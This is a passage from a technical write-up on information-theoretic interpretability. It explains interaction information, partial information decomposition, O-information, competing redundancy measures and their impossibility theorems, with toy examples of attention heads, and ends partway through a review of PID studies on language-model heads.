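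The logarithmic factors can be enormous. When each input has its own neuron, the guaranteed width grows like the eighth power of log D, which is about 25 billion for a million inputs. These theorems describe how requirements grow and can't tell us how many features an actual layer computes. They do show that we can infer little about how many features a layer can compute from how many it can store. Hänni and colleagues also show that suitable random MLPs already make all pairwise ANDs readable, so a trained model may not use such a feature even if a probe finds it.

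It is less clear whether networks learn to compute in superposition during training. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 hidden neurons to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 inputs. It did better than a network that handles 50 inputs perfectly and ignores the rest, so it seemed to compute more features than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) found that the target also included a linear mixture of the inputs, and that the advantage disappeared when this mixture was removed.

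Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained on the clean task. The network again handled half of the inputs and dropped the others when the loss was squared error. It handled all 100 when the loss was the fourth power of the error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily. Each input used 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, and each neuron was used by 10 to 12 inputs. The outputs were systematically too small, with a slope of about 0.81 instead of 1.

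## Redundant, unique and synergistic information from two components

Two heads that write to the same residual stream may carry the same information about a target, different information, or information that only their combination reveals. If X₁ and X₂ are the outputs of the two heads and Y is the target, the sum I(X₁;Y) + I(X₂;Y) can therefore be higher or lower than the total information the two outputs together carry about Y.

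Suppose that half of all prompts are in French and half in English, and that each of two heads outputs one vector for French and another for English. Each head carries 1 bit about the language. Adding these gives 2 bits, but this counts the same bit twice, because the language has an entropy of only 1 bit and the second head adds no information about the language once the first is known.

For the opposite error, take film reviews that contain "good", "not good", "bad" or "not bad", each equally often. One head's output depends only on whether the review contains "not", and the other's depends only on the adjective. The target is whether the review is favourable. Half of the reviews with "not" are favourable, and so are half of those without, so the first head carries 0 bits about the target. The second head also carries 0 bits, since "good" and "bad" each appear in one favourable phrase and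 one unfavourable one. Yet the two outputs together determine the answer, so the true total is 1 bit. (This is the XOR function again, with the negation and the adjective as its inputs.)

### Interaction information

The size of the error has a name, interaction information:

I(X₁;X₂;Y) = I(X₁;Y) + I(X₂;Y) − I(X₁,X₂;Y)

It is +1 bit for the two language heads and −1 bit for the two review heads. It is positive when redundancy outweighs synergy and negative when synergy outweighs redundancy. Some papers use the opposite sign, which matters when comparing results.

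By the chain rule, the interaction information also equals I(X₁;X₂) − I(X₁;X₂|Y). If the outputs of two heads are independent, the first term is zero, so the interaction information cannot be positive. It is symmetric in all three variables, so it does not distinguish the target Y from X₁ and X₂.

An interaction information of zero is hard to interpret. If we combine the two examples, the reviews are in French or English, and each head's output depends on the language as well as on the negation or the adjective. The target is now the language together with the verdict, which has an entropy of 2 bits. Each head alone carries 1 bit about the target, the language, and the two heads together carry 2 bits. The interaction information is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, even though both heads carry the language and the verdict can be read only from the two together. Griffith and Koch (2012) built this case out of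 logic gates in *Quantifying synergistic mutual information*. Harder, Salge and Polani (2012) pointed out in *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* that independent variables also give zero.

### Four parts and three equations

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed to separate redundancy from synergy instead of subtracting one from the other. Their partial information decomposition (PID) splits the joint information into four parts, none of which can be negative. Red is the redundancy, Unq₁ and Unq₂ are the unique information of each source, and Syn is the synergy:

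I(X₁;Y) = Red + Unq₁

I(X₂;Y) = Red + Unq₂

I(X₁,X₂;Y) = Red + Unq₁ + Unq₂ + Syn

Adding the first two equations and subtracting the third leaves Red − Syn, which is the interaction information. Subtracting the first equation from the third gives

I(X₂;Y|X₁) = Unq₂ + Syn

so the information that a second head adds to a first is not all unique to the second head. In the film reviews, the adjective head adds 1 bit for someone who already knows about the negation, and all of it is synergy.

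The left-hand sides are ordinary mutual informations, but there are four unknowns and only three equations. A definition of any one part would determine the others, and Shannon's theory doesn't supply one. Because no part can be negative, the equations do limit the redundancy:

max(0, I(X₁;Y) + I(X₂;Y) − I(X₁,X₂;Y)) ≤ Red ≤ min(I(X₁;Y), I(X₂;Y))

How much this leaves open depends on the case. All values are in bits:

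| What each head records | Target | I(X₁;Y) | I(X₂;Y) | Joint | Possible redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| language; language | language | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| negation; adjective | verdict | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| language and negation; language and adjective | language and verdict | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 to 1 |
| language; length of the review | language and length | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 to 1 |
| French or not; question or not | French question or not | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.811 | 0 to 0.311 |
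| French or not; German or not | French, German or English | 0.918 | 0.918 | 1.585 | 0.252 to 0.918 |

The first two rows need no extra definition. Two heads that duplicate a bit give 1 bit of redundant information, XOR gives 1 bit of synergistic information, and the other parts are zero in both cases.

The third and fourth rows show why the missing definition matters. Most people would say the heads in the third row have 1 redundant bit and 1 synergistic bit, while those in the fourth have 1 unique bit each (assuming language and length are independent). But the three mutual informations are the same in both rows, so no formula that uses only those numbers can give the expected answer for both.

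Williams and Beer filled the gap with a definition of redundancy. For each value of the target, they calculate how much information each source provides about it and take the smaller amount, then average over the values. In the last row of the table, the three languages are equally common and the heads respond to French and German respectively. A head that does not respond rules out one of the three languages, which provides log₂ 3/2 ≈ 0.585 bits. For English, both heads provide this amount. For French, the first head provides 1.585 bits and the second 0.585, and for German it is the other way round. The smaller amount is 0.585 bits for all three languages, so this is the redundancy. The equations then give 1/3 of a bit for each head's unique information and 1/3 of a bit for the synergy. There is synergy because only the two heads together can establish that a text is in English.

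Unlike interaction information, this split depends on which variable is the target. If the target is the French head's output and the sources are the language and the German head, the language alone determines the target, so there is no synergy and the redundancy falls to 0.252 bits. Redundancy minus synergy is 0.252 bits for either choice of target.

Researchers have since proposed many rival definitions of redundancy, and *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (2026) sets out which desired properties no single definition can satisfy at the same time.

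### Two heads and an AND

In the French-question example, half of the prompts are in French and, independently, half are questions. A quarter of the prompts are both, so the target has an entropy of 0.811 bits, and the two heads together carry all of it. If the first head shows that a prompt isn't in French, the answer is no. If the prompt is in French, the answer is equally likely to be yes or no. On average 0.5 bits of uncertainty remain, so the first head carries 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits.

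The two heads' separate amounts add up to 0.623 bits, and the interaction information is −0.189. *Multivariate information measures* (2011) reports that PID gives redundancy as well as synergy here, although the negative interaction information suggests pure synergy. Because the two heads provide equal amounts about "yes" and equal amounts about "no", Williams and Beer's definition counts all 0.311 bits as redundant. This leaves no unique information, and the synergy is 0.811 − 0.311 = 0.5 bits. Harder and colleagues' definition, which is constructed differently, gives the same result. The three equations also allow a redundancy of zero, with 0.311 unique bits for each head and 0.189 synergistic bits.

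Two independent heads can have redundant information about whether a prompt is a French question. If the prompt is neither French nor a question, either head's output is enough to rule out a French question without the other.

In a transformer, the XOR case could be one head that attends to negations and another that attends to adjectives. A later MLP neuron might combine their outputs, which neither head does itself. Two heads that carry the same bit might both attend to the same word, or both read the output of one earlier component. Partial information decomposition (PID) gives the same values in both cases, so it can't distinguish them.

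The split also changes with the prompt distribution, even if the heads compute the same thing as before. Suppose only 10 percent of the film reviews contain "not", while "good" and "bad" remain equally common. The adjective alone now gives the right verdict 90 percent of the time and carries 0.53 bits about it. The negation head alone still carries no information about the verdict, so the redundancy must be zero. All 0.53 bits are therefore unique to the adjective head, and the synergy falls from 1 bit to 0.47 bits.

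### More than two components

With three sources, the number of parts rises from 4 to 18. Some of the new parts combine redundancy and synergy, such as the information that head 1 carries alone and that heads 2 and 3 also carry, but only jointly. Four sources have 166 parts, and eight have more than 5 × 10²². The 12 heads in one layer of GPT-2 small can form 924 groups of six. None of these groups contains another, so every non-empty collection of them defines a separate part, and the total number of parts is at least 2⁹²⁴ − 1, which has 279 digits.

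Harder and colleagues argued that if the target is a copy of both sources, the redundancy between the sources should equal their mutual information. The redundancy would then be zero for the heads that record language and length. *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) proves that with three or more sources, no decomposition of Williams and Beer's kind can meet this requirement and also keep every part non-negative.

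*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) treats the full decomposition as intractable for six or more variables. It lists alternatives, including calculating only selected parts, decomposing small groups of sources and averaging the results, and using a single summary number. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which make 10,296 pairs, so analyzing every pair is feasible, but this would miss any synergy that needs three heads. For example, if three heads each record one independent fair bit, and the target is whether the number of ones is odd, every pair of heads carries 0 bits about the target and all three together carry 1 bit.

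Interaction information isn't a usable summary beyond three variables. Williams and Beer show that for four variables it is +1 bit both for an entirely redundant system, in which all four are copies of one bit, and for an entirely synergistic system, in which the fourth is the parity of three independent bits.

Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying high-order interdependencies via multivariate extensions of the mutual information*, proposed the O-information, which does separate these two cases. It is the difference between two measures of overall dependence. If X₋ⱼ stands for all the variables except Xⱼ, the measures are

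C = Σⱼ H(Xⱼ) − H(X₁,…,Xₙ)

B = H(X₁,…,Xₙ) − Σⱼ H(Xⱼ|X₋ⱼ)

C, the total correlation, is the entropy that the variables would have if they were independent, minus the entropy they do have. B, the dual total correlation, is the joint entropy minus whatever can be learned only by observing one particular variable. The O-information is then

Ω = C − B = (n − 2) H(X₁,…,Xₙ) + Σⱼ [H(Xⱼ) − H(X₋ⱼ)]

For four copies of a fair bit, C is 3 and B is 1, so Ω = +2 bits. For three independent bits and their parity, C is 1 and B is 3, so Ω = −2 bits. These are the largest and smallest possible values for four binary variables. With three variables, the O-information equals the interaction information.

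The sign of Ω shows whether redundancy or synergy predominates in the group as a whole, but a positive value doesn't rule out synergy. Ω adds up over independent subgroups, so ten copies of a bit (+8) and a separate set of three variables related by XOR (−1) total +7 bits. Three copies (+1) and an XOR set (−1) total zero, as does a group whose variables depend on each other only in separate pairs. We can also infer little about any particular pair from the sign. For n binary variables, Ω must exceed n − 3, close to its maximum of n − 2, before Rosas and colleagues' bounds guarantee that every pair is dependent.

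O-information has no target either. If we compute it for 12 heads, a large positive value means their outputs have much in common, but the shared content could be the topic of the text rather than anything that helps predict the next word. Including the target as a thirteenth variable doesn't solve this, because the formula treats it like another head.

The redundancy–synergy index, which treats the target separately from the sources, is the sum of each source's information about the target minus the sources' joint information about it. According to *Characterising directed and undirected metrics of high-order interdependence* (2024), it equals the O-information for two sources and a target, but generally differs for larger groups. Griffith and Koch show that this kind of comparison counts redundancy several times. If ten heads carry the same bit about the target, the index is 10 − 1 = +9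 bits, so adding eight bits of synergy would still leave it positive.

### Exact outputs make everything redundant

In these examples, a head's output takes only a few values and depends on one or two properties of the prompt. A real head's output also varies slightly with other words. If we measure the output exactly, these small variations may be enough to identify the prompt, which would make the decomposition trivial.

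Let S be the prompt, and let A and B be the exact outputs of two heads, each of which has a different value for every prompt. A and B are then both relabelled versions of S, as is the pair (A,B), so all three carry the same information about any property Y:

I(A;Y) = I(B;Y) = I(A,B;Y) = I(S;Y)

From the PID equations we get Unq_B + Syn = I(A,B;Y) − I(A;Y) = 0. Neither part can be negative, so both are zero. The same argument with A and B exchanged shows that Unq_A is zero. Only redundancy remains:

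Red = I(S;Y)

The derivation uses only the three equations and the requirement that no part be negative, so it applies to every definition of redundancy that meets that requirement. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Zhang and Dutta, 2026) uses nearly the same proof for a reasoning step identical to the steps before it.

O-information fails in the same way. The review *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* (2026) notes that invertibly relabelling the individual variables doesn't change it. So n heads that each identify the prompt have the same O-information as n copies of the prompt, which is (n − 2) H(S). For 12 heads and 10,000 equally likely prompts, that is 133 bits, whether the model is trained or untrained.

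The film reviews show how little it takes. Write the negation as x₁ and the adjective as x₂, each +1 or −1, and let each head pick up a trace of the other's input:

A = x₁ + 0.001 x₂

B = x₂ + 0.001 x₁

A now takes four values, 1.001, 0.999, −0.999 and −1.001, one for each phrase, and so does B. Each head's exact output therefore determines the verdict, and the bit that was purely synergistic has become purely redundant. If we add independent Gaussian noise to each output before reading it, the split depends on the noise:

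| Standard deviation of the noise | I(A;Y) | I(B;Y) | Joint | Redundancy | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The values are rounded to two decimals. The second row uses the largest redundancy the equations allow, as in the AND example. In the other rows, the equations almost completely determine the redundancy.

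### When a single head identifies the prompt

We infer that real heads behave like this from the injectivity theorem, which Nikolaou and colleagues proved and tested only for the last-token state. The proof seems to carry over to head outputs, because we can set a head's parameters so that it copies the content of the first position where two prompts differ, which gives different outputs for the two prompts. For a head in a later layer, the same setting works if we also switch off the earlier layers.

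This holds only under certain conditions. We have to read the head's output at the last position of the prompt, because its output at an earlier position can depend only on the words up to that point. The difference between the prompts must also reach the head. Some models restrict certain heads to a window of recent tokens, and in the first layer such a head gives the same output for two prompts that differ only before the window. In later layers, other components may carry the difference to the head. If the set includes prompts of different lengths, the model needs learned position vectors or a start token that never recurs, since otherwise "a a" and "a a a" can produce the same output. The theorem's assumptions also apply, including smooth activation functions and arithmetic without rounding.

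The conditions do not include the width of the head, because projecting the outputs onto fewer dimensions rarely makes different outputs identical. The exact length of each head's output would usually also identify the prompt.

Experts are an exception because the model skips most of them for any given token. An expert's output is zero for every prompt where the model skips it at the last position, so that output can't be used to tell those prompts apart.

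The collapse also happens when a head gives the same output for different prompts, as long as any prompts that share an output also share a value of Y.

In data analysis, limited samples are a bigger problem than the theorem. Suppose a researcher sorts the outputs of two heads into bins so narrow that each of 10,000 prompts has its own bin for each head. If the researcher estimates probabilities by simple counting, each head appears to determine every property of the prompts in the sample, so the information about any target property appears 100 percent redundant. Shuffling the target's values among the prompts exposes the error, because the shuffled target would appear just as redundant.

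### The reading determines the split

If exact outputs make everything redundant, any unique or synergistic information between such heads must come from coarse-graining. The result then depends on both the heads and the coarse-graining, though this doesn't make it arbitrary. In the film reviews, noise with a standard deviation anywhere between about 0.01 and 0.3 leaves nearly the whole bit synergistic. A split that is stable over such a wide range is better evidence about the heads than one computed at a single noise level.

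The precision of our readings can also differ between heads. Suppose the target has an entropy of 1 bit, an exact reading of A gives all of it, and a noisy reading of B gives only 0.3 bits. A alone provides everything the pair does, so B's unique information and the synergy are both zero. The redundancy is 0.3 bits, and A appears to have 0.7 bits of unique information. If we instead read B exactly and A with noise, B appears to have the unique information. Such a difference in precision could easily arise by accident, because adding the same noise to every head gives a more precise reading of the heads with larger outputs.

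Published applications of PID to language models involve choices of this kind before any split is calculated. Halder and colleagues sort embeddings of reasoning steps into discrete categories. *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (Xiu, Luo and Nakayama, 2026) studies 26 models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. The two sources are the average image embedding and the average text embedding, and the target is the model's chosen answer.

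Xiu and colleagues measure what the image alone provides by replacing the text embeddings with noise and recording the probabilities the model then gives each answer. This avoids a form of the collapse. If every image in a data set came with only one question, an ideal observer could work out the question, and hence the model's answer, from the image. The model can't do that when its text input is noise, so the values they obtain describe how the model responds to incomplete input.

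Whether two heads have any synergy can also depend on what the reader can compute. The film reviews are a case of XOR, so their synergistic bit is available only to a reader that can combine the two outputs nonlinearly.

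## Why measures of redundancy disagree

For two sources, the value of redundancy determines the other three parts, because the PID equations fix the sum of redundancy and unique information for each source, and the total of all four parts. If one measure gives t bits more redundancy than another, it must also give each source t bits less unique information and the pair t bits more synergy. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* counts at least 19 proposals for determining redundancy. Studies of neural networks mostly use three of them.

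### Three definitions

Williams and Beer's own measure, which the previous section described in words, is called I_min. It uses the information that a source provides about one value y of the target:

I(X;y) = Σₓ p(x|y) log₂( p(y|x) / p(y) )

The redundancy is then

Red = Σ_y p(y) min( I(X₁;y), I(X₂;y) )

The idea is that if each source provides at least half a bit about a value, half a bit about it is available from either one.

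Barrett proposed minimum mutual information (MMI) in 2015, for Gaussian variables. It takes the minimum after averaging instead of before:

Red = min( I(X₁;Y), I(X₂;Y) )

MMI redundancy is the smaller of the two sources' mutual informations with the target, so calculating it requires only those two quantities. Using it amounts to assuming that the more informative source provides everything the other one does, which leaves the less informative source with no unique information. MMI is never below I_min, because an average of minima cannot exceed the minimum of the averages.

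Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) started from unique information instead. Imagine someone who must choose an action whose payoff depends on the target, and who sees only one of the sources. How well they can do with X₁ depends on the joint distribution of X₁ and Y, and how well they can do with X₂ depends on that of X₂ and Y. The relationship between the two sources makes no difference. Bertschinger and colleagues therefore consider every joint distribution Q of the three variables that leaves these two pairs unchanged, and define

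Unq₁ = min over Q of I_Q(X₁;Y|X₂)

So X₁ has unique information only if it adds information about Y beyond what X₂ provides under every such Q. The redundancy is I(X₁;Y) − Unq₁. The conditional information I_Q(X₁;Y|X₂) equals I_Q(X₁,X₂;Y) − I(X₂;Y), and I(X₂;Y) is the same for every Q, so the Q that minimises the conditional information also minimises the joint information I_Q(X₁,X₂;Y). The synergy is the actual joint information I(X₁,X₂;Y) minus that minimum.

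Under this measure, X₁ has no unique information exactly when X₂ is at least as useful for every decision of this kind. Critics object that the minimum can be reached by correlating the sources artificially. In the French-question example, the two heads are independent, but both have the same joint distribution with the target, so some Q makes them identical and the measure assigns no unique information to either. The measure also covers only two sources, while I_min and MMI extend to any number.

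### Two heads with different facts

These measures disagree on the two-bit copy, in which the two sources are independent fair bits and the target is the pair. An example is the heads that record a review's language (French or English) and its length (long or short). Each head carries 1 bit about the target, and together they carry 2 bits.

Suppose a review is French and long. The language head and the length head each raise the probability of this combination from 1/4 to 1/2, which is 1 bit of information. The same is true of the other three combinations, so I_min gives 1 bit of redundancy. MMI also gives min(1, 1) = 1 bit. The PID equations then leave no unique information and 1 bit of synergy.

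In the Bertschinger measure, Q must preserve how each head depends on the target. The target determines both heads' outputs, so the only possible Q is the actual joint distribution. Someone who knows the length learns 1 bit from the language head, so that head has 1 unique bit. The length head also has 1 unique bit, and redundancy and synergy are both zero.

MMI's synergy follows directly from the PID equations:

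Syn = I(X₁,X₂;Y) − I(X₁;Y) − I(X₂;Y) + min( I(X₁;Y), I(X₂;Y) )

= I(X₁,X₂;Y) − max( I(X₁;Y), I(X₂;Y) )

If redundancy is defined as the smaller of the amounts of information that two heads each carry about a target, synergy is their joint information minus the larger amount. Two heads that carry different facts of equal size are therefore classified as entirely redundant and also synergistic, even though the facts have nothing in common and each can be read from one head alone.

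The next table applies all three measures to examples from the previous section. Each cell gives the redundancy, the unique information of each head and the synergy, in bits:

| What each head records | Target | I_min | MMI | Bertschinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| language; length | language and length | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| language and negation; language and adjective | language and verdict | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
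| French or not; German or not | French, German or English | 0.585, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.918, 0, 0.667 | 0.252, 0.667, 0 |

The first two rows have the same three mutual informations, and only the Bertschinger measure distinguishes them. In the third row, MMI gives the largest redundancy that the equations allow, and the Bertschinger measure gives the smallest.

Halder and colleagues give an example with unique, redundant and synergistic information. The target is three independent fair bits. The first source contains the first bit, the second bit and an encrypted copy of the third. The second source contains the second bit and the key. The Bertschinger measure gives 1 bit unique to the first source, 1 redundant bit and 1 synergistic bit. MMI gives the same answer because the second source has no unique information.

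If we add a fourth bit to the target and only the second source records it, each source carries 2 bits about the target and together they carry 4. The Bertschinger measure now gives 1 bit of redundancy, 1 bit of synergy and 1 bit of unique information for each source. MMI gives 2 bits of redundancy, 2 bits of synergy and no unique information. In general, MMI's redundancy exceeds the Bertschinger measure's by the smaller of the Bertschinger measure's two unique terms.

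### Where the three agree

If the sources and the target are jointly Gaussian and the target is a single number, all three measures agree, and so does the measure of Harder and colleagues. This is why many researchers treat MMI as the standard choice for Gaussian data.

The reason is easiest to see when each source is also a single number. Suppose X₁ has a correlation of 0.8 with the target and X₂ has a correlation of 0.6. Adding the right amount of noise to X₁ lowers its correlation to 0.6, and the noisy X₁ has the same joint distribution with the target as X₂. Anyone with X₁ can therefore make any decision about the target at least as well as anyone with X₂, so X₂ has no unique information. This argument fails when the target is a vector, since X₁ may be better for one coordinate and X₂ for another.

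Even where the measures agree, synergy can come from simple addition. Let Y be the sum of two independent Gaussian sources, X₁ and X₂, and some noise, with a correlation of 0.6 between each source and Y. Each source carries 0.32 bits about Y, and together they carry 0.92. The measures all give 0.32 bits of redundancy, no unique information and 0.60 bits of synergy. The synergy arises because knowing X₂ lets us subtract it from Y, which leaves less noise around X₁. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, so positive synergy between two heads does not imply that anything downstream combines them nonlinearly.

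### Three impossibility theorems

One might hope for a better measure that has all the properties people want. Several theorems rule this out.

*Reconsidering unique information*, by Rauh and colleagues, describes the earliest of these conflicts. It is between the requirement that all parts be non-negative and the identity property, which is Harder and colleagues' requirement for targets that copy their sources.

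To see why, suppose three heads in the film-review example record the negation, the adjective and the verdict, and the target is all three facts. Each head carries 1 bit, but any two facts determine the third, so the target has only 2 bits. Three separate bits don't fit into 2, so if no part is negative, at least one pair of heads must have some redundancy. But the target is also a relabelled copy of any two facts, so the identity property sets each pair's redundancy equal to the mutual information between its two facts. This is zero for every pair, because any two of the facts are independent.

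The step from "all three facts" to "any two of them" assumes that relabelling the target changes nothing. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, point out that the original proof made this assumption without stating it. They also show that the identity property is needed only for independent sources. With two sources there is no conflict, and the Bertschinger measure meets all the requirements.

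Their main theorem does apply to two sources, and it doesn't mention the identity property. It concerns three properties that mutual information has:

- No part is negative.
- Invertible relabelling of the variables changes nothing.
- Redundancy obeys a target chain rule: the redundancy about a pair (Y₁,Y₂) is the redundancy about Y₁ plus the redundancy about Y₂ given Y₁. The conditional term is the redundancy recomputed for each value of Y₁ and then averaged.

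No PID has all three properties. The proof uses the two heads that record the negation and the adjective, with the negation and the verdict together as the target. We can apply the chain rule to this target starting with either the negation or the verdict.

If we start with the negation, the heads share no information about it, because the adjective head carries none. Once we know the negation, the negation head's output is constant and provides no information about the verdict, so the heads share none about the verdict either. The total redundancy is 0 bits.

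If we start with the verdict instead, the heads share 0 bits about it, because neither head alone carries any information about it. But once we know that the review is favourable, the phrase must be "good" or "not bad", so either head's output determines whether it contains "not". The same holds for unfavourable reviews. The heads therefore share 1 bit about the negation once the verdict is known, and the total is 1 bit. The two calculations have the same target, except for the order of its two components.

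Allowing negative parts does not by itself remove this contradiction. The proof uses non-negativity only to show that a source with no information about the target shares none, and that two sources that each determine the target share all the information about it. Any measure that keeps the other two properties must give up one of these consequences as well.

Gutknecht (2026), in *Partial Information Decomposition When Some Sources Are Known*, proves a similar result about conditioning on a source. Suppose we already know the output of a third head and want the redundancy between two others. We could take the three-head decomposition, discard what the third head provides, and regroup the rest. Or we could recompute the two-head decomposition for each output of the third head and average. The source chain rule requires the results to agree:

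Red( (X₁,X₃), (X₂,X₃); Y ) = I(X₃;Y) + Red( X₁, X₂; Y | X₃ )

With three or more sources, no PID satisfies this rule and keeps every part non-negative.

Gutknecht's counterexample also works with reviews. Suppose half the reviews are in English and half in French, and half of those in each language are favourable. One head is active if a review is in English or favourable, a second is active only if it is both, and a third encodes the language. For French reviews, the first head is active only when the review is favourable, and the second is always off. For English reviews, the first head is always on, and the second is active only when the review is favourable.

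For either language, one of the first two heads is constant, so the recomputed redundancy is zero. When the language is not given, each of these heads carries 0.311 bits about the verdict, and together they carry only 0.5 bits. They must therefore share at least 0.123 bits, none of which can come from the language head, because it carries no information about the verdict. Under both I_min and MMI, the regrouped decomposition gives 0.5 bits of redundancy and the recomputed one gives 0. A statement about "the redundancy of two heads given a third" therefore has to specify both the method and the measure.

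### Several quantities under one name

These theorems may mean that "redundancy" doesn't refer to a single quantity. The two-bit copy also suggests this. If we think of the target as two facts, each head gives information about only one of them, so the heads share no information. But we could also label the four combinations A, B, C and D, with A for "French and long" and D for "English and short". When the answer is A, each head's output rules out D. Ruling out one of four equally likely answers provides log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.415 bits, which the heads seem to share.

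The shared-exclusion measure makes this precise by basing redundancy on what two observers, one for each source, both know. Its redundancy for the two-bit copy is 0.415 bits, rather than 0 or 1. It satisfies both chain rules but allows negative parts. Suppose a review says "not bad", and one observer sees "not" while the other sees "bad". Both know that the review contains "not" or "bad" (or both). This leaves "not good", "bad" and "not bad", of which only the last is favourable. Their common knowledge lowers the probability of the correct verdict from 1/2 to 1/3, so the redundancy for this review is −0.585 bits. Matthias and colleagues accept that such a negative value can be read as misinformation, but they think any measure with negative parts needs an explanation of this kind.

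Riedl and Rosas draw a more practical conclusion from the incompatible requirements. If no measure is best for every purpose, researchers should choose one that suits their question and data. For example, one might ask how much someone could disclose about the target without revealing anything about either source alone. For the French-question target, the most is 0.311 bits, disclosed by announcing whether exactly one of the two conditions holds. The synergy under I_min, MMI and the Bertschinger measure is 0.5 bits, so none of them measures this amount.

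These two readings are compatible. The theorems show that no measure can have every desired property, but they don't make any particular measure meaningless. The Bertschinger measure, for example, has a definite meaning for someone choosing which of two sources to consult. The practical advice is harder to follow when the question is only whether two heads are redundant, because that doesn't determine which measure to use.

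Riedl and Rosas also recommend reporting a second measure from a different family, one that could disagree with the first. One study of language-model agents compared MMI with I_min, but this is a weak check. Both measures compare amounts of information regardless of whether the content is the same, and both give the same wrong value for the two-bit copy.

Some researchers have taken the more radical step of dropping the PID equations, which avoids the contradictions. Matthias and colleagues object that the parts then no longer add up to the mutual information. If redundancy and unique information don't sum to the information a source carries, it is unclear what either measures.

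### Conclusions that don't depend on the measure

As long as no part is negative, the three mutual informations limit every part, whichever measure we use. The limits on redundancy from the previous section imply

max( 0, I(X₁,X₂;Y) − I(X₁;Y) − I(X₂;Y) ) ≤ Syn ≤ I(X₁,X₂;Y) − max( I(X₁;Y), I(X₂;Y) )

max( 0, I(X₁;Y) − I(X₂;Y) ) ≤ Unq₁ ≤ min( I(X₁;Y), I(X₁,X₂;Y) − I(X₂;Y) )

MMI gives the highest possible values for redundancy and synergy, and the lowest possible values for the unique information in each source. A large synergy under MMI may therefore disappear under another measure, but if MMI gives zero synergy, so does every other non-negative measure.

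Suppose one head carries 0.6 bits about the target, another carries 0.05, and together they carry 0.9. The redundancy is then between 0 and 0.05 bits and the synergy between 0.25 and 0.30, so the choice of measure hardly matters. If each head carries 0.5 bits and together they carry 1, the redundancy, the synergy and each head's unique information can each be anywhere from 0 to 0.5 bits, depending on the measure.

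As in the first case, whenever MMI's redundancy is near zero, so is the redundancy under every other non-negative measure, and the synergy is close to the joint information minus the two separate amounts. Riedl and Rosas apply this to people working with an AI system. On questions that neither the person nor the AI can answer alone, each one's separate information is near zero, so Riedl and Rosas conclude that any synergy doesn't depend on the measure. In practice, the bound relies on estimates, and their errors can accumulate when the synergy is calculated as a difference between them.

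Riedl and Rosas describe MMI as an upper bound for every valid redundancy measure, but this holds only if negative parts are excluded. In the example with English and favourable reviews, Gutknecht reports that a measure by Finn and Lizier gives 0.42 bits of redundancy between two heads that carry only 0.311 bits each. The shared-exclusion measure gives negative redundancy for the negation and adjective heads, which is below the bound but reduces the synergy about the verdict from 1 bit to 0.415.

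Some combinations of the parts are the same even under these measures, because the PID equations alone determine them. These include redundancy minus synergy and the difference between the two unique informations. Another is the sum Unq₁ + Syn, which is how much information an observer of both heads would lose by no longer seeing the first. For the heads that record language and length, this loss is 1 bit, whether a measure counts it as unique or synergistic.

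## What has been measured on attention heads and layers

Researchers applied PID to small neural networks well before applying it to language models. Tax, Mediano and Shanahan (2017) followed the hidden neurons of small generative networks through training and found that they first learned redundant information about the target and then specialised. Ehrlich and colleagues (2023) estimated how many neurons one has to read together to recover a piece of information about an image's label, and found that this number fell from layer to layer. Proca and colleagues (2024) found more synergy in networks that had learned several tasks. Clauw and colleagues (2024) used higher-order information measures to anticipate grokking, a sudden jump from memorising to generalising late in training.

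Attention heads and layers output vectors with many dimensions, so the studies below all start by reducing each one to something simpler, such as the length of its output vector or the position it attends to most.

### Synergy between the lengths of head outputs

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, studied the attention heads of Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models and the experts of DeepSeek V2 Lite. They used 60 prompts, ten for each of six kinds of task, from correcting grammar to writing a dialogue in which one character comforts another. Each model generated a 100-token response to every prompt. At each token, they recorded one number per head, the length (L2 norm) of the weighted average of its value vectors:

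a(t) = ‖ Σⱼ αⱼ vⱼ ‖

For an expert, the number was the length of its output vector.

Each response therefore gives a series of 100 numbers for each head, and the study compares these series in pairs. The sources are the two heads' lengths at one token, and the target is their lengths at the next token, rather than something outside the heads such as the next word.

### Integrated information decomposition

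Mediano and colleagues developed integrated information decomposition (ΦID) for systems that change over time. It splits the time-delayed mutual information

I(X₁,X₂ ; X₁′,X₂′)

where X₁ and X₂ are the values of two heads at one token, and X₁′ and X₂′ are their values at the next. In ΦID, information takes one of the four PID forms at the first token and one of the four at the next, which makes 16 parts. For example, information that is unique to the first head and then becomes redundant has spread to the second head. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues use only two of the 16 parts, the redundancy that stays redundant and the synergy that stays synergistic.

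Calculating them requires a redundancy function that covers both tokens. With MMI, let F(a→b) be the information that a reading a at the first token provides about a reading b at the next. A reading can be 1, 2, 12 (both heads together) or 1∧2 (either head by itself). F(1→12) is simply I(X₁;X₁′,X₂′), and wherever 1∧2 appears, F takes the smaller of the values for 1 and 2. The persistent redundancy is F(1∧2→1∧2), the smallest of the four mutual informations between one head now and one head at the next token. The persistent synergy takes two steps:

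G(a) = F(a→12) − F(a→1) − F(a→2) + F(a→1∧2)

Syn→Syn = G(12) − G(1) − G(2) + G(1∧2)

Suppose that the length of each head's output has just two equally likely values. Three simple pairs of heads give these results, in bits:

| Behaviour of the two heads during a response | Total | Persistent redundancy | Persistent synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep the same length throughout | 1 | 1 | 0 |
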